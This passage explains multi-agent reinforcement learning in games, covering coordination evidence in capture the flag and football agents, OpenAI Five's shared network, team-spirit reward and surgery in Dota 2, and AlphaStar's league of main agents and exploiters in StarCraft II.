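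The fetch results have the same problem. A lone player has to run to the enemy base and back for every flag. With two players, one can walk to the enemy base while the other carries a flag home, and pick up the next flag as soon as it appears. Two agents with the fixed habit could end up running this relay without having learned to coordinate. The researchers say that FTW learned a coordination strategy, and it may have, but an agent that is better at navigating a maze would also collect more flags. Testing each agent alone, and then with a partner that wandered at random, would have helped to distinguish coordination from better navigation.

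The rise and fall in how often agents followed their teammates also has more than one possible explanation. The DeepMind team wrote in 2019 that following fell out of favour "as agents learn to cooperate in a more complementary manner". That fits the later rise in home defence, since one agent can guard while the other attacks. But the agents may instead have become good enough individually to gain little from staying together. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from how often a behaviour occurs. They would have to change what the teammate does and see whether the agent responds.

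Better evidence comes from a habit the New York Times describes, in which an agent races towards the opponents' base when its teammate is about to score. The agent's action seems to depend on the teammate's situation, and the neuron for a flag-carrying teammate suggests how the network could keep track of it. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the policy uses it. Overall, the evidence suggests that the agents had learned to take some account of what a teammate was doing. The paper does not test whether they also adjusted to who the teammate was, for instance by defending more beside a weak defender. They won games in teams with people, but a policy that suits most partners could do that without adapting to any of them.

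### Direct tests in football and cooking

A DeepMind team that included two of the capture the flag researchers, Guy Lever and Thore Graepel, soon ran the missing kind of experiment in a simpler game, two-against-two football. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), the team trained 32 agents, again with evolved reward weights. They then changed one part of what a player observed, such as its teammate's position, and measured how much its choice of action changed. Early in training, the ball affected a player's actions far more than the other players did. After about 5 billion steps, the teammate's position had a growing effect, larger than that of either opponent's position.

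They also set up a situation in which passing was clearly a good idea: two opponents stood in front of the player with the ball, and a teammate was free on one side. With the teammate on one side, an early version of the agent made no successful passes in 100 trials, and a late version made 76. With the teammate on the other side, the number rose from 31 to 56. The late version's decision depended on where its teammate stood, which the capture-the-flag analysis had not proved about its agents.

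*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes a similar progression with jointed, human-like bodies. Early in training, both teammates crowded around the ball. By the end, exactly one of them was close to it more than 85 per cent of the time. Passing was less convincing, as players kicked towards their teammate's side only about 60 per cent of the time in a test where random kicks would score 50 per cent. Each team also consisted of two copies of one agent, so the study provides weaker evidence than capture the flag about how agents play with unfamiliar partners.

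Adapting to a particular partner is harder. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Their agent trained with partners that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve, and it could decide which job its partner did. It learned to give new partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent changed the assignment.

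Linear probes could recover the partner's speed from this agent's memory. They did much worse on an agent that had met the same variety of partners but had no control over their jobs. They did better on an agent that had trained with only one partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 200 facts, because an agent's memory can contain information about a partner that it never needed during training.

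The Overcooked result also suggests that capture the flag was a poor setting for learning about individual teammates. The agents there could not assign jobs to each other, and matchmaking mostly paired them with partners of similar strength. They had much more reason to track who was carrying the flag than to learn what a particular teammate was good at.

### What later work made of population training

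The 2019 football project supports the idea of evolving rewards. Its agents began with a reward for moving towards the ball, which helps beginners but soon makes both teammates chase it. The relative weight of that reward fell quickly as the population evolved, and the players spread out.

The project also exposed a weakness in choosing agents by Elo rating. Among its trained teams, A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against B, B did so in 71.1 per cent against C, and C in 65.3 per cent against A. B had the highest Elo rating, which implied that it would beat A. Selecting by Elo may therefore discard an agent that does well against the opponents that higher-rated agents struggle to beat. The humanoid project replaced Elo with a measure designed for such circular results.

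Jaderberg and colleagues had themselves named two other weaknesses: populations tend to lose their diversity, and selection is greedy, favouring whatever works soonest. Doulazmi and colleagues use the learning rate to explain how this happens. Lowering it often brings an immediate gain, because the agent stops making large changes and refines what it already does. Agents with higher rates score worse at the next comparison and are replaced, although they might have found something better later. Over long runs on simulated movement tasks, population-based training could do worse than random search, which tries settings at random and never copies anything. To fix this, they split 32 agents into four groups that select at different intervals, the slowest 50 times less often than the fastest. Agents from the slow groups can then replace fast ones that have got stuck.

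Training against a varied pool of opponents has become a standard method in competitive games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that training only against an opponent's current version may fail or progress slowly for lack of diversity. The methods it describes train against a pool of earlier policies, whereas the 30 capture-the-flag agents were all still learning. DeepMind called population-based multi-agent learning a foundation of AlphaStar, which used both current and past players. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) applies the idea to game strategies that language models write as computer programs. A new program joins the pool once it wins 60 per cent of its games against the programs already in it, and Elo ratings determine which programs the models develop further.

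Researchers who study cooperation also use populations to supply training partners. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes two such methods. Fictitious Co-Play adds earlier versions of each agent, which stand in for less skilled partners, and Maximum Entropy Population-based Training rewards agents for making the population more varied. Adding partners for variety takes more computation because each one must be trained. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) found a strong correlation between population size and how well agents coordinate with new partners, but argues that existing methods cannot scale efficiently enough to provide the variety they need. It proposes a training method that does not depend on population size.

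## How did OpenAI Five coordinate five heroes in Dota 2?

Copies of a single network controlled all five OpenAI Five heroes, and in training a hero's teammates were always copies of that network too. DeepMind, by contrast, drew its capture-the-flag teams from 30 agents with different networks. Using a single network makes the heroes' coordination somewhat easier to explain than it looked to spectators.

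### One network, five copies

The final network had about 159 million parameters, 84 per cent of them in an LSTM, a common type of recurrent layer. Copies of this network controlled the five heroes. The copies had identical parameters, but each kept its own summary of the game so far.

The five copies of the network also received almost identical observations, because heroes on the same team in Dota 2 share everything they see. Only a few inputs differed, such as the terrain around the hero, its previous action and its distance from other units. Each copy also received a description of the hero it controlled, which allowed the same network to send one hero into a fight and keep another out of it.

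Berner and colleagues added one direct connection between the five copies of the network. Each copy condenses its observations into a long list of numbers before passing them to the LSTM. At each position in the first quarter of that list, all five copies take the largest of their five values. If the copies have 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.3 at some position, all five continue with 0.7. This lets each copy respond to the few inputs that only its teammates received.

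### Coordination without communication

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the system had no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. That is less clearly true of the final version. Training adjusts the layers that produce the pooled numbers, and the inputs that differ between copies include each hero's last action, so the copies could in principle have learned to signal to one another. The pooled numbers carry processed observations but not the contents of the LSTM, so a hero has no direct way to pass on a plan formed a minute ago. Berner and colleagues did not train a version without the pooling, and they thought the inputs that differ between heroes might be unnecessary.

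The five copies of the network had no channel for messages, but they would have had little need for one. Their shared parameters worked like a detailed playbook that five people have memorised and apply to the same map. If the playbook calls for the healer to retreat and the others to attack in a given situation, nobody has to announce it. Training could adjust all five roles together because they were all in the same network.

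Each copy of the network draws its action at random and separately, which can split the team. If two enemy towers are equally good targets and every copy gives each a probability of one half, all five heroes pick the same tower only 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or once in 16. But the network can break the tie with something every copy observes, for instance by favouring the tower nearest to the team's strongest hero, so that all five copies put nearly all the probability on the same tower. If the heroes still set off for different towers, they can regroup, because each copy observes where the others are going.

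In OpenAI Five, "coordination without communication" means that the agents already share nearly everything communication would normally provide. Fitting five roles together over a 45-minute match is still a hard learning problem. But human teams still talk even though they also share vision, while the agents never had to make themselves understood to a partner with different habits or work out what such a partner intended.

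### Did the copies share a plan?

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the heroes' LSTMs. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to use a hero's LSTM state to predict later events, such as the team destroying a tower. OpenAI Five trained on 34-second slices of play. When a slice ended before the event, as often happened, the decoder was trained to match its own prediction at the end of the slice, discounted for the delay.

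The decoders could predict team objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the world champions, OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was in position. In the second game they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting this when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

Berner and colleagues plotted the predictions for each hero separately. For several buildings, the decoders predicted that all five heroes would take part, and all five did. For a few others, the decoders left out one or two heroes, who turned out to be busy elsewhere on the map. This is consistent with the copies having compatible expectations about who would do what.

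The decoders' predictions are weaker evidence that the heroes were following a plan. The decoders also predicted the enemy's attacks, which OpenAI Five did not plan. A good summary of the situation may be enough to predict that five strong heroes near a weak tower will destroy it. To show that the predicted objective guides the heroes, researchers would have to alter the LSTM state and see whether the team changed course.

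### Training against present and past versions

OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against past ones. The games against past versions were meant to prevent what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its current version but forgets how to play against any other opponent.

The program saved a new opponent every ten iterations and gave each one a quality score q. It then chose opponent i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). If the past version won, its score stayed the same. If the current version won, the past version's score changed to

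qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. Dividing by pᵢ gives a rarely chosen opponent a larger reduction when it does play and lose. On average, an opponent's score therefore falls at a rate that depends on how often it loses and not on how often the program picks it. Early in training, when the agents improved quickly, old versions soon dropped out. Later the program kept a much wider range of them in use.

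Unlike the hide-and-seek agents' value function, OpenAI Five's had no privileged information about enemy actions hidden by the fog of war. Each update used up to about 3 million time steps of play. Learning slowed significantly when Berner and colleagues delayed the use of this experience by about eight versions of the network, or a few minutes in a project of many months.

### The shaped reward

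Each hero received 5 points for winning. OpenAI added smaller, more frequent rewards based on what experienced players consider good play. A hero gained 0.6 points for every 100 gold and lost 1 point for dying. Destroying one of the outermost towers earned every hero 2.25 points, two-thirds of which came gradually as the tower lost health. OpenAI subtracted 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero because the gold and experience from a kill would otherwise have made the total reward too high.

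Before scaling, destroying a barracks earned 6 points and winning the game earned 5. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. Heroes grow so powerful during a game that, without this scaling, the late game would have produced most of the reward and training would have neglected the opening. After 30 minutes the factor was 0.6³, or 0.216, so a barracks was worth about 1.3 points and a win was still worth 5.

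OpenAI's team set OpenAI Five's reward weights at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards. By contrast, evolution adjusted the reward weights in capture the flag.

### Team spirit

Some rewards, such as those for towers, went to every hero in full. Others, such as those for gold, went only to the hero who had earned them. Team spirit, τ, determined how much of these individual rewards the team shared. If ρᵢ is what hero i earns itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

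rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With team spirit τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The total is still 10 because team spirit only redistributes the reward. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 10, and with τ = 1, each of the five receives 2.

Since the average contains a fifth of the hero's own reward, the formula can also be written as

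rᵢ = (1 − 4τ/5)ρᵢ + (τ/5) × (sum of the four teammates' rewards)

Suppose that a hero can die, for a reward of −1, so that a teammate can collect 500 gold, for a reward of +3. With τ = 0.3, the hero's reward changes by −0.76 + 0.18 = −0.58, so training discourages the sacrifice. With τ = 0.8 the change is −0.36 + 0.48 = +0.12, and with τ = 1 it is +0.4. The sacrifice raises the hero's reward only when τ is above about 0.71, although it benefits the team as a whole at any setting.

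Full sharing from the start makes learning harder because beginners receive rewards for things they had nothing to do with. If the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, a hero under full sharing needs about five times as much experience to detect the effect of its own actions as it does with no sharing. With τ = 0.3, it needs only about 2.5 per cent more. This is a rough calculation, since heroes in the same fight don't earn rewards independently, but it suggests that a little sharing slows learning very little.

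Berner and colleagues compared levels of reward sharing in runs of about a week, at an eighth of the scale of their later full training run. Agents with no sharing learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125. Runs with sharing set to 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those at 0.5 reached 150 and 175 fastest. The researchers expected full sharing to be best late in training, since the team's success is the real aim, but these runs were too short to test that.

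OpenAI gradually raised OpenAI Five's team spirit (τ) from 0.3 to 1. For an earlier version, it had raised τ from 0 to 1, and William Lee, a Dota commentator known as Blitz, said that playing against that version felt like facing "five selfless players". At τ = 1 that is almost literally true, because a hero gets the same reward for gold whichever teammate collects it.

### Five heroes in one lane

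Three lanes connect the two bases, and human teams usually spread out across them. At one stage, OpenAI's agents preferred to move down a single lane as a group of five and fight anyone they met. Staying together is perhaps the easiest form of teamwork to discover, and it brought rewards quickly, but it gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes.

OpenAI responded by assigning each hero at random to some of the lanes in training games. A hero in the wrong lane lost 0.15 points a second, so in seven seconds it lost about as many points as it would by dying. The assignment ended at a random point in the game. Agents later trained without lane assignments did about as well, so the remedy may have been unnecessary.

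The style of play changed considerably over the ten months. Early agents looked for large fights and could not recover if they fell behind. Later ones gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when they were losing. They also moved heroes between parts of the map much more often than humans do. Team spirit should encourage heroes to let a stronger teammate take the gold, though nobody tested whether it caused this behaviour.

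### Learning from wins and losses alone

OpenAI also trained a small-scale version whose reward depended only on winning or losing. All five heroes therefore received the same reward, so team spirit had no effect. The agents reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the scripted bot's rating of about 105, but they needed far more experience than agents trained with the shaped reward. They played the opening less effectively but seemed to coordinate their fights better towards the end of the game.

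Capture-the-flag agents trained only on wins and losses stayed close to random play. The discount factor probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI used 0.99996 for this run, so at the start of a 45-minute game the final result still counted for a little under half its value, whereas in capture the flag it counted for practically nothing. The Dota run suggests that some teamwork can develop without the shaped reward or team spirit, which mainly make it develop much faster.

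### Surgery

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 while Valve kept updating the game and OpenAI kept changing the network. Restarting after every change would have been too slow and expensive. Instead, the researchers transferred the trained parameters to each new version, a procedure they called surgery. Where possible, the new network had to behave exactly like the old one at first:

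π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s)) for every game state s

Here π is the policy and E is the program that turns the state of the game into numbers for the network.

Adding an observation is the simple case. Suppose part of the network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the researchers want to add x₃, the time until the next neutral creeps appear. They start with 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0x₃, which gives the same result as before. If the new information is useful, training changes the zero to another value.

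Other changes were harder, such as doubling the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018. OpenAI gave the new connections small random values, as large as it could make them without a noticeable loss of skill. Setting them all to zero would have left the new units identical, and training could never have made them differ.

OpenAI had to add new actions carefully because one hero's mistakes affect what all the others learn. Buyback, for example, lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once. When OpenAI first let the policy control it, the agents used it badly, and their whole strategy began to adapt to allies and enemies who misused it. OpenAI solved this by introducing such changes in a few of the training games and slowly raising the proportion to 100 per cent.

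In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated part of the work. Their program traces which inputs affect which parameters in the old and new networks to identify the parameters it can keep. When they added 12 new observations for each hero to the network that had played OG, the program transferred 98.68 per cent of the parameters in about 38 seconds.

### Rerun

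After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment, without surgery. Training took two months and about 20 per cent of OpenAI Five's compute. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

Without surgery, training from scratch after each of about twenty major changes, at two months per run, would have taken roughly 40 months instead of ten, though Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they would have made fewer changes in that case. But surgery also appears to have limited OpenAI Five's skill, which levelled off below that of an agent trained in the final environment from the start. Rerun could not have replaced the whole project, because OpenAI needed the ten months to arrive at the environment and settings that Rerun used.

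OpenAI had planned to raise team spirit to 1, but Rerun surpassed the original OpenAI Five with a maximum of 0.8. Full reward sharing was evidently not needed to reach that level of play.

The order of learning mattered in at least one case. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that anyone can pick up after its owner dies and drops it. In the original run, OpenAI introduced it after team spirit had reached 1, and it caused no trouble. When Rerun's agents could buy it from the start, their skill sometimes declined. Berner and colleagues suspect that rewards became too unpredictable when such a valuable item could change owners, and that full reward sharing had reduced this effect in the original run, but they did not test this explanation.

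### The record against strong teams

| Date | Opponent | Setting | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Public | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Public | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | Public | 0–1 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 |
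| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Public | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five lost only one game on 5 August, after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it. Before that game began, the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 per cent (OpenAI, 2018).

The two defeats later that month were at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the AI had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Until six days before the event, the AI had trained with an indestructible courier for each hero, whose steady deliveries of healing items supported constant attacks. At the event, each team had a single courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI did not blame the defeats on this change. It thought the system needed more training, fewer bugs, and learned decisions in place of the remaining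 scripted ones.

In the eight months that followed, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams, ten of them in private. The last two were against OG. The first lasted 38 minutes and was back-and-forth for most of that time, according to *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers* (Vazquez, 2019). OpenAI Five lost several heroes about five minutes in. After 18 minutes, it killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered its own in the middle lane, and its estimated chance of winning rose to 95 per cent. The second game lasted 21 minutes.

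OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since The International to eight times as much training compute. The new version beat the 2018 one in 99.9 per cent of games, although they played under the newer rules, which the old version had not trained on. OpenAI also doubled the LSTM three days after the second defeat, and the network grew from about 44 million to 157 million parameters. The effects of longer training and a larger network cannot be separated using the match record.

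### Has anything matched it since?

Dota 2 is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game. The closest later result to OpenAI Five's comes from the Chinese company Tencent, whose researchers trained an AI to play another MOBA, Honor of Kings. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the AI won 40 of 42 matches (95.2 per cent) against professionals and 97.7 per cent of 642,047 matches against players in the game's highest rank. It could play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17.

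Tencent's system also used one set of parameters for all its heroes. The training differed because 40 heroes allow about 214 billion pairs of teams, and an agent trained on them in random order learns poorly. Tencent therefore divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network for each group on one fixed match-up. It then trained a single network to imitate all four, and finally trained that network on random teams.

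This record is stronger than OpenAI Five's in number of games and range of heroes, but Honor of Kings is a simpler game. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that it has a smaller map, shorter matches and fewer hero skills. No system since OpenAI Five appears to have beaten a top professional team at Dota 2.

The most prominent recent attempt is in League of Legends, a third game of this type. *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* (Ngo, November 2025) reported that Musk wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human team in 2026. Musk said the model would be able to play any game. According to Sheep Esports, the reigning world champions, T1, accepted, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss it. *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, in International Business Times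 Australia, described the exhibition match as scheduled for 2026. As of early December 2026, the match does not appear to have taken place.

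## Why did AlphaStar need a league of opponents?

OpenAI Five trained by playing against its current version and some of its past versions. In *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the final results, DeepMind reported that playing against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong StarCraft II agents. It instead used league training, in which some agents exist only to find ways to beat the agents it wanted to improve.

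### How self-play can go round in circles

DeepMind illustrates the problem with three StarCraft II units. Void Rays fly, Immortals cannot shoot at flying units, and Stalkers can. Suppose three strategies, each built around one of these units, have the following invented win rates:

- Void Rays beat Immortals in 90 per cent of games.
- Immortals beat Stalkers in 60 per cent.
- Stalkers beat Void Rays in 60 per cent.

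An agent that starts with Void Rays and plays against itself will learn to build Stalkers, which beat Void Rays. It will then learn to build Immortals, which beat Stalkers, and then Void Rays again, which beat Immortals. Each version beats the one before, but after three changes the agent is back where it started. Strategies that beat one another in a circle like this are called non-transitive.

Self-play works only if beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part, in which the player with the higher rating does better, and a cyclic part, in which every player's gains and losses cancel out. If φ(v, w) is v's chance of beating w minus one half, then

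φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

where f is a player's rating and c is the cyclic part. In the example, f is 0.1 for Void Rays, 0 for Stalkers and −0.1 for Immortals. From the ratings alone, Void Rays would beat Immortals in 70 per cent of games and Stalkers in 60 per cent, so they would simply be the best strategy. The cyclic part shifts each result by 20 percentage points and closes the circle.

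Fictitious self-play, the method that DeepMind found insufficient, trains an agent against all its past versions in equal proportion. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of strategies it produces approaches an equilibrium. In this example, the equilibrium is to play Stalkers two-thirds of the time and each of the other two strategies one-sixth of the time, which wins half the games against any of the three. Void Rays have a higher average win rate across the three strategies, at 60 per cent, but an opponent who expects them can counter them with Stalkers. A policy's exploitability is how badly it loses to an opponent that has learned to target it.

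In practice, an agent that trains against a large pool of its past versions wastes many games on opponents it nearly always beats. If only a few of those versions use a strong counter-strategy, the agent can keep losing to them with little effect on its overall win rate.

### Learning from human games first

AlphaStar chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them well.

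The researchers therefore began with imitation. They trained a network for each race to predict the actions of human players in the top 22 per cent, using 971,000 recorded games. They then refined the networks on 16,000 games won by much stronger players, which raised their win rate against Blizzard's built-in Elite bot from 87 to 96 per cent. Each network also received a summary of the player's strategy, called z, which listed the first 20 units and buildings and everything else the player had used during the game. By changing z, the researchers could make the same network play many strategies.

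The researchers then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the result of the game. They used no discounting, so the result counted in full even for the first action. To keep the agent from abandoning human strategies, they added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and those of the imitation network. In some games, main agents also earned rewards for following a z taken at random from the human games.

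As in hide-and-seek, AlphaStar's value function had privileged information during training, in this case the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, including those observations raised the average win rate from 22 to 82 per cent.

### Main agents and exploiters

During reinforcement learning, the league determined who played whom. Twelve agents learned at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent.

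| Type of agent | Opponents | When it saves a copy | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35%); all past players (50%); past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing too often | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
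| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every copy |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in them, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Resetting an exploiter to the imitation network lets it abandon one strategy and look for another.

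When an agent A plays past players, the program favours the ones it finds hardest to beat. It chooses opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C), where f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

Here x_B is A's chance of beating B, the sum covers all candidate opponents C, and p controls how strongly the program favours hard opponents. Suppose A beats three past players in 90, 60 and 30 per cent of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, so A plays them in about 1.5, 24 and 74 per cent of these games. Fictitious self-play would give each a third of the games. A player that A always beats has a weight of zero and is never chosen.

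An exploiter that has just returned to the imitation network would learn little from opponents that beat it every time, so the program then uses f(x) = x(1 − x), which is highest for an evenly matched opponent. The same three players would then get 17, 44 and 39 per cent of the games.

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI processors, with 16,000 games running at once. The league ended up with almost 900 saved players.

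### Is this a form of cooperation?

AlphaStar plays one against one, but DeepMind compares its training league to a group of friends practising together. A training partner helps by "exposing the flaws of their friend" and doesn't try to beat everyone. An exploiter has this role in the league, so it can concentrate on a single trick that works against the main agent, even if that trick would fail against most players.

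The cooperation comes from how the researchers arranged the training. Exploiters receive a reward for winning, as main agents do, but none for making a main agent stronger. When the main agent learns to counter an exploiter's trick, the exploiter's reward falls. The league therefore shows how researchers can use rivalry between agents to improve one of them, but it is not evidence that the agents learned to help each other.

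### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in smaller runs, with one map, one race and 10 billion steps. A main agent training for 44 days at the reported 50,000 steps a second would process about 20 times as many steps. In the Elo ratings below, a bot that does nothing scores 0.

| What the researchers varied | Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | None | 149 |
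| | Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| | Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| | The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| | The same, with the strategy summary z | 1,540 |
| Choice of opponents | All past players equally | 1,143 |
| | Past players, favouring hard ones | 1,273 |
| | Self-play | 1,519 |
| | Half self-play, half past players, favouring hard ones | 1,540 |
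| Agents in the league | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | All three types | 1,824 |

Human data made by far the largest difference. Without it, the agent was weaker than Blizzard's Very Easy bot, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning initialized from human play scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Penalizing the agent for departing from human play added another 380. Learning without demonstrations is still hard with limited compute. In *Two-Bridge* (2026), agents trained from scratch on ordinary hardware rarely won in most versions of a much smaller StarCraft II task.

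Self-play alone scored only 21 points below the mixed scheme, but its agent forgot more, which supports training against past opponents. The researchers measured each agent's win rate against the past version that beat it most often. Averaged over training, this was 46 per cent for self-play and about 70 per cent for the other methods, so the self-play agent usually had a past version that beat it more than half the time. Forgetting might also matter more over 44 days of training than in these short runs.

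Adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points, enough to win about three games in four under the paper's version of the Elo formula. It improved the league as a whole even more. When the researchers compared leagues, with each using its least exploitable mixture of players, the score rose from 6 per cent with only main agents to 35 per cent with main exploiters added and 62 per cent with all three types of agent.

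The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run. Agents that had trained against league exploiters may have been better prepared for them, so some of the final gain of 131 points could come from the choice of test opponents.

### Results on Battle.net

The researchers entered AlphaStar on Battle.net under anonymous names, with a limited camera view and a cap on its rate of actions. The imitation networks alone reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players. After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5 per cent. The final version was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8 per cent of the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

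The final version played only 30 games with each race, so the differences between races are less certain than its overall level. Its opponents also changed between games and did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so the games did not test how it would do against someone who played it repeatedly to look for a weakness.

### How circular is StarCraft II?

Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million trios of saved players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. Since 900 players can form about 121 million trios, roughly one in 40 was circular. Only about 200 of the circular trios consisted entirely of main agents, and the rest included an exploiter. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, which is good evidence that their training was not cycling through the same strategies.

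The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent saw the same trend when they rebuilt AlphaStar for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), but they concluded that the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses that still existed. They note that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar on Battle.net with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base.

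Those defeats support Tencent's explanation. They are especially strong evidence because DeepMind's researchers had tested the main agents against 17 hand-picked strategies, including a cannon rush, and found that the agents improved during training. An exploiter that starts again from imitation may not have time to learn how to beat a main agent that has trained for weeks.

The theory helps explain why a league needs different kinds of agents. Balduzzi and colleagues found that training players to fix their weaknesses can make a population less varied. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and if all three strategies train this way, they become more alike. They therefore proposed training each player against those it already beats, so that it develops its strengths. In two small, highly non-transitive games about dividing up resources, this method produced stronger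 populations than self-play or fictitious self-play.

AlphaStar's main agents do the opposite, since they mostly play against past players they struggle to beat. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a varied population, whereas DeepMind wanted one robust agent per race and relied on the exploiters for variety.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that such games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be average but few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well. If a population contains every strategy at one level, an agent that beats them all must belong to a higher level. If the population is small, it leaves some strategies out, and an agent can keep switching between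 strategies at the same level without improving. This is a reason to keep hundreds of past players, and it suggests that imitation may also have helped by starting the agents above the widest part.

It is less clear how well StarCraft II itself fits this picture. *A-PSRO* (2023), which tests a new training method on results from AlphaStar's league, classes those results as strongly transitive. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that such data describe the players AlphaStar produced, and not necessarily the game. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock, paper, scissors, where someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. The cannon rush suggests that AlphaStar's league had likewise missed some of StarCraft's counter-strategies.

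### Smaller leagues and better exploiters

Several later groups trained StarCraft II agents with much less computing power, and their difficulties show what the league depends on. For *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first built a small copy of AlphaStar's league that processed experience at a thirtieth of the original's speed. It had one main agent and four exploiters, all playing Zerg. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the exploiters tried few other units.

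Part of the problem was how long exploiters took to train at Tencent's scale. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with a main agent within a day or two of being reset to the imitation network. The same amount of training would have taken Tencent more than ten days, and with less training the exploiters were too weak to be useful.

Han and colleagues made two main changes to the league. They started some exploiters from imitation networks specialised in a single strategy, such as an early attack with workers. They also let exploiters continue from a saved exploiter that still won 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, instead of always starting again. In week-long comparisons, the new league produced stronger main agents and much more varied exploiters.

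The researchers also argued that keeping their main agent close to their human imitation network, which was weaker than AlphaStar's, held the agent back. After 42 days, they added a penalty for moving too far from the agent as it was about 12 hours earlier, and the agent began to improve much faster. The imitation penalty that gained AlphaStar 380 points may therefore depend on having good play to imitate.

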